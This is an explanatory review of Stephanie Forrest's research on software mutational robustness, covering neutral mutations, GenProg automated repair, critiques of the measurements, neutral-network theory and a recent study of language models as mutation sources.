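# Stephanie Forrest's research on software mutational robustness and neutral networks in code

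## The biological analogy and the definition of software mutational robustness

Software mutational robustness is the fraction of random edits to a program's code that leave the program passing all its tests. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2013) measured it in 22 programs and found an average of about 37%. The preprint dates from 2012 and the journal issue from 2014. Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico and the Santa Fe Institute, was the paper's senior author, and Eric Schulte was her doctoral student.

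An edit of this kind is a mutation: it copies, deletes or swaps statements that the program already contains. The tests form a test suite, a set of inputs with expected outputs. A mutation after which the program still passes every test is neutral. The vocabulary comes from evolutionary biology, and so does the larger claim, that robustness makes software evolvable, meaning able to yield useful new variants through mutation and selection. (The authors also conjecture that decades of selection by programmers made software robust in the first place.)

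### The fragility view

Schulte and colleagues contrast their result with what they call folk wisdom, the belief that software is a precise mechanism that small changes easily break. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra stated this belief forcefully in 1988 in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. Pressing a little harder on a pencil makes the line a little thicker, but Dijkstra argued that programs have no such continuity. He wrote that changing a single bit "can have the most drastic consequences" and that there will never be a sensible measure of distance under which small changes have small effects.

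When a correspondent challenged the second half of that claim, Dijkstra (1992) replied with a short proof in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*. Suppose that flipping any one bit in a store of n bits changes the stored value by at most 1. At most n flips turn any pattern of bits into any other, so no two values can differ by more than n. But n bits can hold the numbers from 0 to 2^n − 1. For eight bits that range is 0 to 255, whereas under the assumption it could be no wider than 0 to 8. Some bits must therefore be "heavy", unless the designer accepts an exponentially larger store.

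The proof is sound, but it covers only the worst case. In an ordinary eight-bit number, the top bit is worth 128 and the bottom bit is worth 1, and the proof doesn't address how often a random change hits a high-value bit. It also applies to bits in a store, not to statements in a program. Dijkstra can be right that any edit might be disastrous even if a third of edits turn out to be harmless. His 1988 talk also warned that people misunderstand computers because they reason by analogy with familiar things. That warning is harder to dismiss, because the case for evolvable software rests on an analogy.

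### Neutral mutations and neutral networks in biology

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the heritable information in its genome, from its phenotype, the body and behavior that information produces. In the software analogy, the code is the genotype, the program's behavior when run is the phenotype, and performance on the test suite stands in for fitness.

In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* that most mutations that spread through a whole population must be neutral or nearly so. Biologists had assumed that a mutation spread this far only if it raised fitness. Comparisons of hemoglobin and other proteins across species gave a rate of about one amino-acid replacement every 28 million years in a chain of 100 amino acids. Such a chain takes up only 300 of the roughly 4 billion nucleotide pairs in a mammal's genome, so if the rest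 of the genome changes at the same pace, a new nucleotide pair replaces an old one somewhere about every two years. J. B. S. Haldane had estimated that selection could produce only about one replacement every 300 generations, because each one requires selection to remove individuals from the population. Kimura concluded that selection could not account for most replacements, and that they spread by random drift, the chance changes in how common a mutation is in a finite population.

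Whether a mutation is neutral in this sense depends on how small a fitness difference selection can act on. Schulte and colleagues cite an estimate that about 16% of non-equivalent mutations are effectively neutral in fruit flies and about 30% in hominids, whose effective populations are about a hundred times smaller. Chance outweighs weak selection in a small population, so more mutations behave as if they made no difference. Similarly, a coarse software test suite lets through mutations that a finer one would catch.

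An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide that folds back on itself, and biologists can use algorithms to predict the fold (the phenotype) from the sequence (the genotype). There are 4^n sequences of length n but only about 1.8^n folds, according to Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*. At 30 nucleotides, there are about 10^18 sequences for some 45 million folds, or an average of roughly 25 billion sequences per fold. The distribution is very uneven, but even a fold with a frequency of one in a million has about 10^12 sequences that produce it. Wagner credits Peter Schuster and colleagues with showing in 1994 that single mutations often connect the sequences that produce the same fold. Such a connected set is called a neutral network, and a population can drift across it one mutation at a time without losing the fold.

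### Whether robustness helps adaptation

At first glance, robustness should hinder adaptation, because if a third of mutations change nothing, a third of the opportunities for improvement are lost.

In a sample of 75,000 RNA sequences, Wagner found that the more robust an individual sequence was, the fewer distinct new folds lay one mutation away from it (a rank correlation of −0.64). But folds whose sequences were more robust on average bordered on a greater variety of other folds (0.55). The second correlation is partly due to how Wagner estimated that variety, since his estimate includes a factor for how common the fold is, and robust folds tend to be common. Separate evidence does show that two sequences with the same fold usually border on different new folds. When Wagner pooled the new folds found around 100 sequences from one neutral network, the distinct ones typically came to 60%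 of the total count, compared with the 1% expected if all the neighborhoods had been identical. A neutral mutation therefore leaves the fold unchanged but affects which new folds the next mutation can produce. Geneticists use the term epistasis when the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (2010), Draghi, Parsons and colleagues built a population model to find out when robustness helps adaptation. Each mutation is neutral with probability q, which is the robustness. Otherwise it produces one of the K phenotypes that the genotype can reach, out of P alternatives in the whole landscape. A neutral mutation gives the genotype a new set of K reachable phenotypes. The model calculates the average time until the best phenotype appears after an environmental change makes one of the P phenotypes the best.

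An individual is adaptable if the new best phenotype is among the K it can reach by mutation. A mutation produces a new adaptable genotype with probability q × K/P, and a mutation in an adaptable individual produces the best phenotype with probability (1 − q)/K. Increasing q raises the first probability and lowers the second, so the wait for the best phenotype is shortest at an intermediate q. When q is near zero, most mutants die, little neutral variety builds up, and the population may contain no adaptable individuals. Adaptable individuals are plentiful when q is near one, but their mutations rarely change the phenotype.

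This holds only if K is smaller than P. If every phenotype is one mutation away from every genotype, drift provides no benefit and robustness only slows adaptation. Larger populations and higher mutation rates also bring the waiting time closer to that simple rule. The main result still held when Draghi and colleagues relaxed their assumptions, for instance by letting a neutral mutation replace only part of the neighborhood. It also held when checked against simulated RNA of 40 nucleotides, where K was about 19, P was over 60,000, and a neutral mutation replaced about 30% of the neighborhood.

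Schulte and colleagues cite the model, but they measured only the software counterpart of q and have no estimate of K or P for a program. Their claim about evolvability is therefore possible under the model, but the model does not establish whether real programs fall in the range where robustness helps.

They also cite a contrary result from Smith, Husbands and O'Shea. *Neutral Networks and Evolvability with Complex Genotype-Phenotype Mapping* (2001) studied the evolution of neural networks that steered a robot toward a white triangle while ignoring a white square. In one run, the best fitness stalled from generation 100 to generation 477, although the population kept moving through the space of genotypes. If this drift were helping the search, later controllers should have had better offspring than earlier ones. The researchers applied 100,000 mutations to the best controller of each generation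 and saw no such trend. They then restarted evolution ten times from each of five points in this period. The median time to full success ranged from 932 to 1,597 generations, with no significant difference between the starting points.

This was one run of one task, and individual restarts took between 107 and more than 10,000 generations, so noise could easily have hidden a modest effect. The experiment also tested whether evolvability rises as drift continues, not whether a robust population adapts faster than a fragile one. A longer report by the same team, Smith, Husbands and O'Shea, *Evolvability, Neutrality and Search Difficulty*, gives mild evidence that it does. A controller design that evolved faster also suffered fewer harmful mutations, though the team could not say whether this fully explained the difference in speed. They later found, in *Local evolvability of statistically neutral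 GasNet robot controllers*, that evolvability does vary among equally fit controllers, mostly during population takeovers.

Theoretical models usually change one position at a time in a genotype of fixed length. The robot mutations changed several positions at once and could lengthen or shorten the genotype. Smith and colleagues suspected that neutrality is less useful under these conditions, which would explain their original result. Mutations to software look more like the robot case than like RNA, because deleting a statement shortens the program, and one statement may be a loop containing dozens of others.

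### Random edits that repaired programs

Forrest and Weimer came to the question through their work on fixing bugs automatically. In 2009, with ThanhVu Nguyen and Claire Le Goues, they built a system, later named GenProg, that fixes bugs by making random edits. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* described the method. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, varies them at random, scores them and lets the better ones reproduce. Researchers had mostly used it to evolve small programs from scratch. GenProg starts from an existing C program with a bug, a few positive tests that the program passes, and a negative test that it fails.

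GenProg first records which statements run during each test. Statements that run only during the failing test are the most likely to contain the fault, so they receive a weight of 1. Those that also run during a passing test receive 0.01 or zero. GenProg then makes 40 variants of the program and mutates them at the suspect statements by deleting a statement, inserting a copy of another statement after it, or swapping it with another. It never writes a new statement, on the assumption that a program that lacks a check in one place probably contains a similar check elsewhere. Each variant that compiles scores 1 point for each originally passing test it passes and 10 for passing the originally failing test. Variants with higher scores are more likely to be recombined with the original program to produce the next generation. The search ends when a variant passes every test, or after ten generations.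 GenProg then removes unnecessary edits from the result.

One of their examples is a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, it prints the right answer, 55, and then loops forever. A variant that printed its second number and stopped would pass this negative test. A positive test on 1071 and 1029 rules that variant out, because it would print 1029 instead of 21. GenProg's repair inserts a copy of the program's existing exit command right after the line that prints the answer.

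The weights greatly narrow the search. In *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) reported that only 34 of the 8,068 statements in a 21,553-line Tetris game ran during the failing test and during none of the passing ones. Even so, GenProg did surprisingly well for a method that edits at random. It found a patch for each of ten programs, which totaled 63,000 lines. A little over half of the attempts succeeded, and the successful ones needed fewer than 40 evaluations of candidate programs on average.

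A search this short should rarely succeed if most edits break the program. One explanation for its success is that many edits are harmless, so a variant can gain a helpful change without losing its other functions. Another is that each program had only two to six positive tests, so damage to anything they didn't cover would have gone unnoticed. Schulte and colleagues favor the first explanation but concede that they have no definitive evidence of how much robustness contributes to repair.

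### The definition

To measure robustness directly they needed a formula. Let P be a program, T a test suite that P passes, and M a set of mutation operations. Then

MutRB(P, T, M) = (number of single mutants of P that compile and pass all of T) ÷ (number of single mutants of P)

A single mutant is the program P with exactly one mutation. Mutants that fail to compile stay in the denominator, so they count as failures. Suppose that 100 of 600 mutants do not compile, 290 compile but fail at least one test, and 210 pass every test. The robustness is 210/600, or 35%. A program of realistic size has too many possible mutations to try them all, so the researchers draw a random sample.

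A program's measured mutational robustness depends on the tests and the mutations used as well as on the program itself. With an empty test suite, every mutant that compiled would count as neutral. Schulte and colleagues acknowledge that a competent programmer could design mutations to produce any level of robustness. They defend their choice of copying, deleting and swapping code on the grounds that these operations are simple, resemble changes to DNA, and are things programmers do every day.

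In Wagner's terms, software mutational robustness is the robustness of a genotype, because it describes the neighbors of one particular program text. In RNA, more robust genotypes tend to have fewer new phenotypes nearby, so a high score alone does not indicate evolvability. The biological argument also depends on neutral variants forming connected networks and having neighborhoods that differ from one another.

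Schulte and colleagues illustrate a neutral mutation with quicksort, a sorting method that picks one element of a list, moves smaller elements to its left and larger ones to its right, and then calls itself on each side. If the list is 4, 2, 7, 1, 6 and quicksort picks the 4, the list might read 2, 1, 4, 7, 6 after the first pass. The call `quick(left, r)` then sorts the left part into 1, 2, and `quick(l, right)` sorts the right part into 6, 7. A mutation that swaps the two calls makes the program sort the right part first, but the output is still 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 because the two parts share no elements and neither call uses the other's result.

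The swapped quicksort computes exactly the same function as the original, so software engineers would call it an equivalent mutant. Schulte and colleagues use a handwritten pair of programs to show something stronger, that two programs can compute different functions and both be correct. The specification, meaning what the program is required to do, is to return the smallest number in an array of three. One program compares the three numbers, and the other sorts the array and returns the first element. Given the four numbers 5, 4, 3, 1, the first program returns 3 and the second returns 1. Neither is wrong, because the specification covers only arrays of three.

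A neutral mutant may be of either sort, or it may contain a fault that no test in the suite reveals. The formula counts all three alike.

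## Experiments on single mutations

Schulte and colleagues chose their 22 programs to cover a wide range of testing. Fourteen are ordinary systems programs, such as the search tool grep and the web server lighttpd, and their test suites vary widely in quality. Four are benchmarks from the Siemens collection, for which software-testing researchers have written thousands of tests per program. The last four are textbook sorting programs of under 40 lines, with a ten-test suite that executes every statement and processor instruction. Together, the programs have more than 150,000 lines of C and 23,151 tests.

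The team mutated each program at two levels. Source-level mutations copy, delete or swap whole C statements, and assembly-level mutations do the same to single processor instructions, of which there are about three per statement. For each program at each level, the team made at least 200 variants with each of the three operators, or at least 600 in all.

To exclude mutations that pass for trivial reasons, the team mutated only code that the tests execute, since a change anywhere else always passes. They also counted variants only once if they compiled to the same optimized assembly code, which removes changes such as adding a statement after a return, where it can never run. According to Schulte's doctoral dissertation, *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, variants that ran far longer than the original counted as failures.

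On average, 36.8% of the variants were neutral, with 33.9% at source level and 39.6% at assembly level. The neutral share varied much more at assembly level, where the standard deviation was 22 points, compared with 10 at source level. The lowest share for any program at either level was 21.2%.

To see whether C was a special case, the team also compiled versions of the four sorting algorithms written in C, C++, Haskell and OCaml, then mutated the resulting assembly code. Robustness averaged about 28%. The results support Schulte and colleagues' conclusion that robustness occurs across languages, but the amount varies. The C++ versions averaged 39.5% and the OCaml versions 18.6%. Quicksort in OCaml had a robustness of 11.4%, below the 21.2% that the paper gives as its minimum.

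### Oddities in the published scores

Seven of the 14 systems programs have a source-level score of exactly 33.3%, and four more score between 33.0% and 33.4% with their original test suites. This is very unlikely to be chance, because even if all eleven programs had a true robustness of one third, scores from samples of 600 variants would typically differ from that value by about two percentage points. Each operator accounts for 200 of the 600 variants, or one third, so a mistake in generating or counting variants by operator could explain the pattern. The paper's results section contains no discussion of it. Without an explanation, the source-level scores of the systems programs deserve little weight.

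The audio encoder oggenc has an assembly-level score of 22.1% with a suite of ten tests and 72.3% with a suite of 40. For a fixed set of mutants, adding tests can't raise the score, because each test is another chance to fail. But the team built the two suites independently, and the larger one executes 59% of the program's statements instead of 38%, so the mutations fell on different code. The score can rise if the larger suite runs a lot of code without checking the results closely. A 50-point rise is still surprising, and it shows how much one program's score can depend on the suite.

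### Whether weak tests inflate the score

The main objection to the 37% figure is that it may reflect bad tests rather than robust software. Schulte and colleagues showed that bad tests can raise the score by writing a deliberately poor suite for bubble sort, which checked only that the program compiled and ran without crashing. Robustness was 84.8% under this suite, compared with about 27% under the proper one. *Software is Not Fragile*, a study of C, C++ and CUDA code, similarly reports that up to 89% of the mutants that compile run without error. In the 2014 data, the image library tiff, with ten tests, scores 90.4% at assembly level. This is higher than bubble sort's score under the crash-only suite, which suggests that tiff's tests catch little besides crashes.

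Schulte and colleagues answer the objection by comparing their three groups of programs. Average robustness is 26.7% for the sorting programs, about 30% for the Siemens programs and 43.7% for the systems programs, whose tests execute an average of only 38% of their statements. They consider this variation relatively small and note that the lowest scores in the three groups are almost identical (21.2%, 21.2% and 22.1%). They conclude that robustness is an inherent property of software.

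The systems programs score over 60% higher than the sorting programs, and a group's lowest score describes only its most fragile program. Most of the difference arises at assembly level, where the systems programs average about 48% and the sorting programs about 25%. Weak tests may not explain the whole difference, because the groups also differ in size and purpose. Read cautiously, the results suggest that a little over a quarter of mutations are neutral even under thorough tests, and that weak tests may add as much as 17 percentage points for ordinary programs.

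Weak tests are unlikely to explain all of the measured robustness. The best evidence is the Siemens program space, which has 9,126 lines and 13,494 tests but still shows robustness of 37.7% at source level and 32.1% at assembly level.

Schulte's dissertation offers a reason why better tests might lower the score only slightly. When he mutated the sorting programs and counted how many of ten inputs each variant sorted correctly, most variants got either all of them right or none, so one test is enough to catch most of the broken variants. This may not hold for a large program with many features, where a mutation can break one feature and leave the others working.

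In *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*, Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment on six well-tested Java libraries. They found that the number of tests executing a statement explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how often mutations to that statement were neutral. They took this as a sign that some code is inherently easy to change.

But in their figures for whole libraries, the share of neutral variants falls as test coverage rises. In the two libraries with the highest coverage, where tests execute about 95% of the statements, 16% to 18% of the compiling variants were neutral. In jgit, which has the lowest coverage at 70%, 30% were. The other three libraries fall in between, and among them too, higher coverage goes with a lower share. This pattern is what one would expect if careful testing lowers robustness, but six libraries are too few to show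 that it does. The two findings are compatible, because many tests can run a statement without any of them checking what it does.

A small trial by Baudry, Allier and Monperrus (2014), in *Tailored Source Code Transformations to Synthesize Computationally Diverse Program Variants*, addresses the objection more directly. They used 100 neutral variants of JUnit, a framework for running Java tests, to run the test suites of three other projects. The suites ran correctly in 80% of cases. In the other 20%, a variant that had passed all of JUnit's own tests went wrong in ordinary use.

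### A manual review of bubble sort

Tests cannot show whether a neutral variant is really correct, so Schulte and colleagues inspected 35 neutral source-level variants of bubble sort by hand. They judged all 35 to be valid sorting programs and grouped them by how they differed from the original:

| Difference from the original | Variants |
|---|---|
| Different whitespace in the output | 12 |
| Change to internal variables that does not matter | 10 |
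| Extra or redundant computation | 6 |
| Equivalent or redundant condition | 3 |
| No explicit return value | 2 |
| Change in code that never runs | 1 |
| Removed optimization | 1 |

If the 35 variants were a random sample, finding no faults in them means that probably fewer than one in ten of bubble sort's neutral variants are faulty. That is good evidence for bubble sort, but the program is tiny and its test suite covers everything, so the review doesn't show how many neutral variants of grep or tiff contain faults.

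Whether a variant counts as faulty also depends on the specification. The study's specification required only that the program print the sorted integers separated by whitespace, in any amount. If another program read the output and expected exactly one space between numbers, the 12 whitespace variants would be faulty, and bubble sort's source-level robustness would fall from 27% to about 18%.

The authors also say that 29 of the 35 differ from the original in ways that mutation testing would require a test to detect. That number seems too high, because only the 14 whitespace and return-value variants change the program's visible output. The other 21 do different work internally but compute the same function, which makes them equivalent mutants in the usual sense. A test could distinguish some of them from the original, but only by measuring running time or looking inside the program.

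### The dispute with mutation testing

Developers who use mutation testing run almost the same experiment but interpret the results in the opposite way. They make small changes to a program and count how many of the mutants the tests detect, or "kill". A mutant that survives is either equivalent to the original, which makes it a nuisance, or a sign that the tests have a gap. On this view, a robustness of 37% mostly reflects gaps in the test suites.

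Schulte and colleagues argue that a surviving mutant can be correct without being equivalent to the original program. Suppose that programs a and b both satisfy a specification but compute different functions, and that b is a surviving mutant of a. In mutation testing, b's survival means either that the tests are inadequate or that b is equivalent to a. But the tests are right to pass b, because it is correct, and b is not equivalent to a, because it computes a different function. The two explanations therefore cover every case only if all correct programs for a given specification compute the same function. A test written to kill b would impose a requirement that is not in the specification, and might later reject a correct program.

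The pair of programs that find the smallest of three numbers was meant to illustrate this. A mutation tester could reply that the two programs are equivalent on every input that matters, because they differ only on arrays of other lengths, which the specification excludes. That reply fails when a specification allows several outputs for the same input. Harrand and colleagues give the example of a function that computes hash keys, the numbers a program uses to file items and find them again. Deleting one line changes the keys, but almost any key will do as long as the same item always gets the same one.

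The logical point is therefore sound, but it is unclear how many neutral mutants it applies to. Schulte and colleagues searched the mutation-testing literature for counts of equivalent mutants and found four, ranging from 6.17% to 9.92% of all mutants. These are far below 37%, which fits their view that most neutral mutants are not equivalent. But all four counts come from Mothra, a system for Fortran programs. Its operators make finer changes, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another, so the rates may not transfer to copying, deleting and swapping statements. In the bubble sort review, 21 of 35 neutral variants left the output unchanged, so roughly 16% of all mutations to that program would be equivalent.

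The best defense of mutation testing is that surviving mutants are useful in practice, even if not all of them are faults. A developer can treat each one as a prompt to consider a new test, and may decide that none is necessary. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing*, which draws on the work of more than 30,000 developers, describes many mutants as redundant, equivalent or "simply uninteresting", and presents a process that shows mutants to developers as goals for new tests. Industrial experience suggests that this works, since developers who see surviving mutants write more tests, and the mutants are often related to real bugs. However, reviewing mutants takes time. Schulte's dissertation cites research in which classifying a mutant took 15 minutes on average, and other research in which people classified mutants correctly only 80% of the time.

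One of the Java variants shows how hard it can be to separate the two readings. The Gson library has a method that converts a description of a data type into a form that a program can save. A mutation replaced the body of the method with a line that returns its input unchanged. The altered method ran about 6,000 times across 624 test cases, all of which passed. Harrand and colleagues classify the method as optional functionality. A mutation tester would say that the test suite is missing a test of whether the conversion works.

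The same team inspected dozens of neutral variants by hand and found bugs among them, mostly in code that only one test executes. Such code makes up more than half of the statements in their libraries, and they don't report how many variants had bugs. The share of neutral variants in large programs that are faulty therefore remains unknown.

### How the choice of mutations changes the score

Harrand and colleagues report that 23.9% of their Java variants were neutral and call this the same order of magnitude as the 33.9% for C source code. The Java figure leaves out variants that do not compile, which the C figure counts as failures, following the 2014 definition. By that definition, 23,445 of the 180,207 Java variants were neutral, or 13.0%.

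The Java team also used different mutations: adding, deleting and replacing statements. Replacing a statement, unlike swapping two, destroys the original. Among variants that compiled, 51.8% of additions were neutral, compared with 22.5% of deletions and 15.4% of replacements. Replacements lowered the average because they made up most of the compiling variants. An equal mix of the three would have given about 30%.

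Baudry and colleagues tried nine kinds of mutation on nine Java programs and found 30,184 neutral variants. The neutral share of all variants, including those that did not compile, ranged from under 1% to 30%. Their results for JUnit show how much the kind of mutation matters when the program and tests stay the same. In the "matched" mutations, the tool picks a statement that uses the right data types and renames its variables to fit the new location.

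| Mutation to JUnit | Share that compiles | Neutral, of all variants | Neutral, of those that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random statement | 11% | 8% | 67% |
| Add a matched statement | 56% | 24% | 43% |
| Delete a statement | 63% | 9% | 15% |
| Replace with a random statement | 10% | 2% | 15% |
| Replace with a matched statement | 77% | 10% | 13% |

The Java compiler rejects nearly nine in ten random additions, but two thirds of those that compile do no detectable harm. Additions therefore look fragile by the 2014 measure, which counts rejected programs as failures, and very robust by the measure that counts only programs that compile. A strict compiler lowers the 2014 measure even if the programs that get past it are just as tolerant of change. This may be one reason why the Java scores are lower than the C scores.

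Measured robustness depends on the form of the code, even with the same programs and mutation operators. For his dissertation, Schulte mutated the four C sorting programs in five forms, 1,000 times each. Average robustness was 3.1% for a syntax tree close to what the programmer wrote, 21.0% for the simplified tree used in the 2014 paper, 35.2% for assembly code, about the same for a compiler's intermediate code, and 15.8% for the finished binary file. He attributes the 3.1% to immature editing tools, and the low binary score to the need to keep the file's length fixed and to addresses that the edits cannot update. In the 2014 data, the same programs had scored about 29% at source level and 25% at assembly level, so the order of the two levels was reversed.

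Schulte and colleagues had conceded that a programmer could design mutations to reach any desired score. Harrand and colleagues came close to demonstrating this with a mutation that inserts a call to an existing method and catches any error the call raises. Of the 259,099 variants that compiled, 66% were neutral.

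## Experiments on accumulated mutations and neutral networks

A high rate of neutral single mutations does not prove that a program belongs to a large neutral network, because it covers only the program's immediate neighbors. Suppose a program checks its input for the same error in two places. Deleting either check is harmless because the other still catches the error, but deleting both breaks the program. If every pair of neutral mutations conflicted in this way, a search could take only one neutral step away from the original program.

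Equally fit variants may also form separate networks, with no path of single neutral mutations between them. This happens even in RNA, where researchers can list every variant of a short sequence. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen examined some of the 18-nucleotide sequences that produce a particular fold and found two such networks, one of 51,028 sequences and one of 5,169.

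### The walk from insertion sort

Schulte and colleagues tested how far neutral mutations can change a program, starting with insertion sort, which compiled to 175 lines of assembly code. They mutated it at random until they had 100 variants that passed all the tests. They then added one more mutation to these variants, keeping the neutral results, until they had 100 variants with two mutations each. They repeated this step until every variant had 250 mutations.

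All 100 variants in the final population still passed the tests after 250 mutations each, more than the number of lines in the program. A variant may differ from the original in fewer than 250 places, because a later mutation can undo an earlier one.

Robustness and program length both rose along the walk, possibly because the variants were accumulating useless instructions, which can be changed without harm. To test this, the team repeated the walk and rejected any variant longer than the original. Robustness still rose, though only a little. The cap limits useless code but doesn't eliminate it, since a variant can lose a redundant instruction and later fill the space with an inert one. The variants may also have lost abilities that the tests do not check. The hand review of bubble sort covered only single mutations, and faults that are rare after one mutation could be common after 250.

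Schulte's dissertation adds an experiment on quicksort that shows how much testing for neutrality at each step matters. A guided search started from 1,024 neutral variants and kept only neutral descendants, testing 262,144 programs in all. Schulte also made the same number of variants, with the same spread of mutation counts, without testing the intermediate programs. The guided search found 28,055 neutral variants with more than one mutation, while the unguided search found 1,342. No unguided variant with more than eight mutations was neutral.

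Without the checks, the share of neutral variants fell exponentially with the number of mutations, as it would if each mutation had the same independent chance of being neutral. At a robustness of 35%, about 12% of variants with two mutations would be neutral, and 1.5% of those with four.

The dissertation also has the most direct evidence that neutral variants are connected. In a collection of 50,723 neutral variants with two to four unchecked mutations, only 399 (0.79%) had a non-neutral ancestor. All the others trace back to the original program through neutral mutations alone. In about half of the 399, a later mutation reversed an earlier one. The rest might lie in parts of the program space that neutral steps can't reach, or they may be reachable by a neutral path that nobody has found.

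These results show that a long neutral walk is possible and that neutral variants close to one small program are mostly connected to it. They don't show how common such networks are in large programs, or whether a neutral path leads from insertion sort to a different algorithm such as merge sort. Other evidence on repeated mutation also comes from small programs. Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues mutated three Python programs step by step and found that the proportion of tests passed often stayed the same.

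### Why robustness rises during drift

The insertion-sort walk favors robust variants, even though nobody scored them for robustness. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain the mechanism with two strains that reproduce at the same speed. One in ten mutations is neutral in strain A and one in five in strain B, and all other mutations are lethal. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring and 60% of B's survive. If every offspring carries a new mutation, as in the insertion-sort walk, the figures are 10% and 20%, so B grows twice as fast.

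Van Nimwegen and colleagues calculated how far this process goes. They represented the network as a matrix, with a 1 for each pair of variants connected by a single mutation and a 0 for every other pair. In a large population, the average number of neutral neighbors per individual converges on the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This value depends only on the network's structure and exceeds the average number of neighbors across all variants in the network, unless every variant has the same number.

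Suppose a network has one central variant with four neutral neighbors, each connected only to the center. The average number of neighbors per variant is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6, while the network's largest eigenvalue is 2. At equilibrium, a third of the population is at the center and a sixth is at each outer variant, so the average per individual is 4/3 + 4/6 = 2. The center holds a larger share because it receives mutants from four variants, while each outer variant receives them from only one.

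In the larger RNA network, a sequence had an average of 12.0 neutral neighbors out of 54 possible mutants. The theory predicted that an evolving population would average 15.7, and simulated populations converged on that number. Robustness therefore rose from about 22% to 29%.

The effect occurs only when the population size times the mutation rate is well above 1. Below that, nearly all individuals share one genotype, which drifts over the network and is no more likely to be in one part than another. In the RNA simulations, the effect reached full strength at a product of about 500. The insertion-sort walk had a product of 100, from 100 variants with one mutation per variant per step, so the theory predicts at least some increase.

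To evolve, robustness must also be partly heritable. Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, found that it can't evolve under "house of cards" mutation, in which a mutant's fitness is unrelated to its parent's. The rise during the walk therefore suggests that variants of insertion sort differ in robustness and pass some of it on to their mutants.

The theory doesn't fit software exactly because it assumes that every mutation can be reversed. A program that deletes its only copy of an instruction cannot get it back by copying or swapping. Biologists make similar simplifications. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007), which applies the theory to proteins, ignores that some mutations are more likely than others.

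### Bug fixes around the Unix tool look

A large network helps a search only if it borders on useful variants. In *Neutral Networks Enable Distributed Search in Evolution*, Renzullo, Forrest and Moses (2017) searched for such variants around a buggy copy of `look`, a small Unix program that searches a dictionary. They mapped the surrounding network in ten rounds. In each round after the first, they picked five variants at the edge of the map and generated between one and 16 mutated descendants of each. Two thirds of the mutations copied a statement and one third deleted one. The team discarded any variant that failed a test the original passed.

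The finished map contains 201 programs, including the original. Some variants also pass the test that exposes the bug. They fix it in several different ways, and variants with the same fix form clusters in different regions of the map. Renzullo and colleagues conclude that a population spread across the network would be more likely to find a fix than a single searcher.

The clusters are weak evidence for this, because the method would produce them almost automatically. Each variant on the map descends from another, and a variant that acquires a fix passes it to its descendants unless a later mutation removes it. The presence of several different fixes so close to the original program is more informative. The team did not compare a population with a single searcher.

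Renzullo, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Neutrality and Epistasis in Program Space*, studied look and four other programs (ccrypt, merge, units and zune) and found fixes for bugs whose tests they had held back. Some of these fixes came from positive epistasis, meaning interactions between mutations that raise fitness. Such interactions produced 4.63% of all repairs, and 9% of those to look, but 62.5% of the unique repairs. (Passing the tests was enough to count as a repair, so these are patches in the stricter sense.)

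The two percentages are compatible because a search finds the same easy repair many times, and each rediscovery adds to the total number of repairs but not to the number of unique ones. If there were 16 unique repairs, for instance, ten would come from epistasis, even though the search seldom found any of those ten. Because 62.5% is exactly five in eight, the number of unique repairs may well be small, which would make the percentage uncertain.

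Even so, this is some of the most relevant evidence for the claim that neutral networks make software evolvable. A search that tries only single mutations of the original program will miss a fix that needs two. If the first of the two is neutral, a search along the network can keep it until it finds the second.

### Mutation by language models

In *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2025) evaluated language models as a source of mutations for improving existing software, as an alternative to copying, deleting and swapping code at random. Models can make coherent changes that random edits would rarely produce. However, the case for neutral networks depends on repeated mutation spreading a population out, and a model may keep making the same changes.

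Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested this by removing selection. They gave a model a short program written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid, asked for a mutated version, fed that version back to the model and continued for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, whatever it did. The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs. Another 150 chains used a standard random mutation, which replaces part of the program with randomly generated code.

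The team counted the distinct programs and "skeletons" in each chain. A skeleton is a program's structure without its particular actions, directions and conditions, so changing "turn left" to "turn right" produces a new program with the same skeleton. The random chains visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons each. Of the model-driven chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. Many settled into short cycles, such as alternating between two programs.

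The wording of the request had a large effect. Across 30 repeated chains, asking for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about the same as random mutation, while asking for "a small mutation" led to 52 programs and 1.7 skeletons. Results also varied by model. In a comparison of seven models, one chain from Claude Sonnet 4 visited six programs with a single skeleton, while one from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited 301 programs and 225 skeletons.

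This comparison had only one chain per model and prompt, and it did not include the strongest models available by late 2026. The result may not apply to ordinary programming languages, which are far more common in the models' training data. Gurkan and colleagues did not measure what the programs did, so their chains are not walks on a neutral network. Every valid offspring survives in these chains, and they converge because the model tends to produce certain forms. In the convergence that van Nimwegen and colleagues described, robust variants become common because more of their offspring survive. The study implies that replacing random edits with a model's edits could reduce exploration of a neutral network, even if each edit is more sensible.

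### Why programs tolerate mutations

It is unclear whether software and organisms are robust for the same reason. Schulte and colleagues compare their average of 36.8% with the estimates for fruit flies (16%) and hominids (30%), and with a yeast experiment in which almost 40% of gene deletions were neutral. But they warn that it is hard to draw conclusions from such comparisons, because many factors affect robustness in organisms, including how stable the environment is and how central a gene is. The figures also measure different things, since a yeast deletion removes a whole gene, and the fruit fly and hominid estimates exclude equivalent mutations, which the software score includes.

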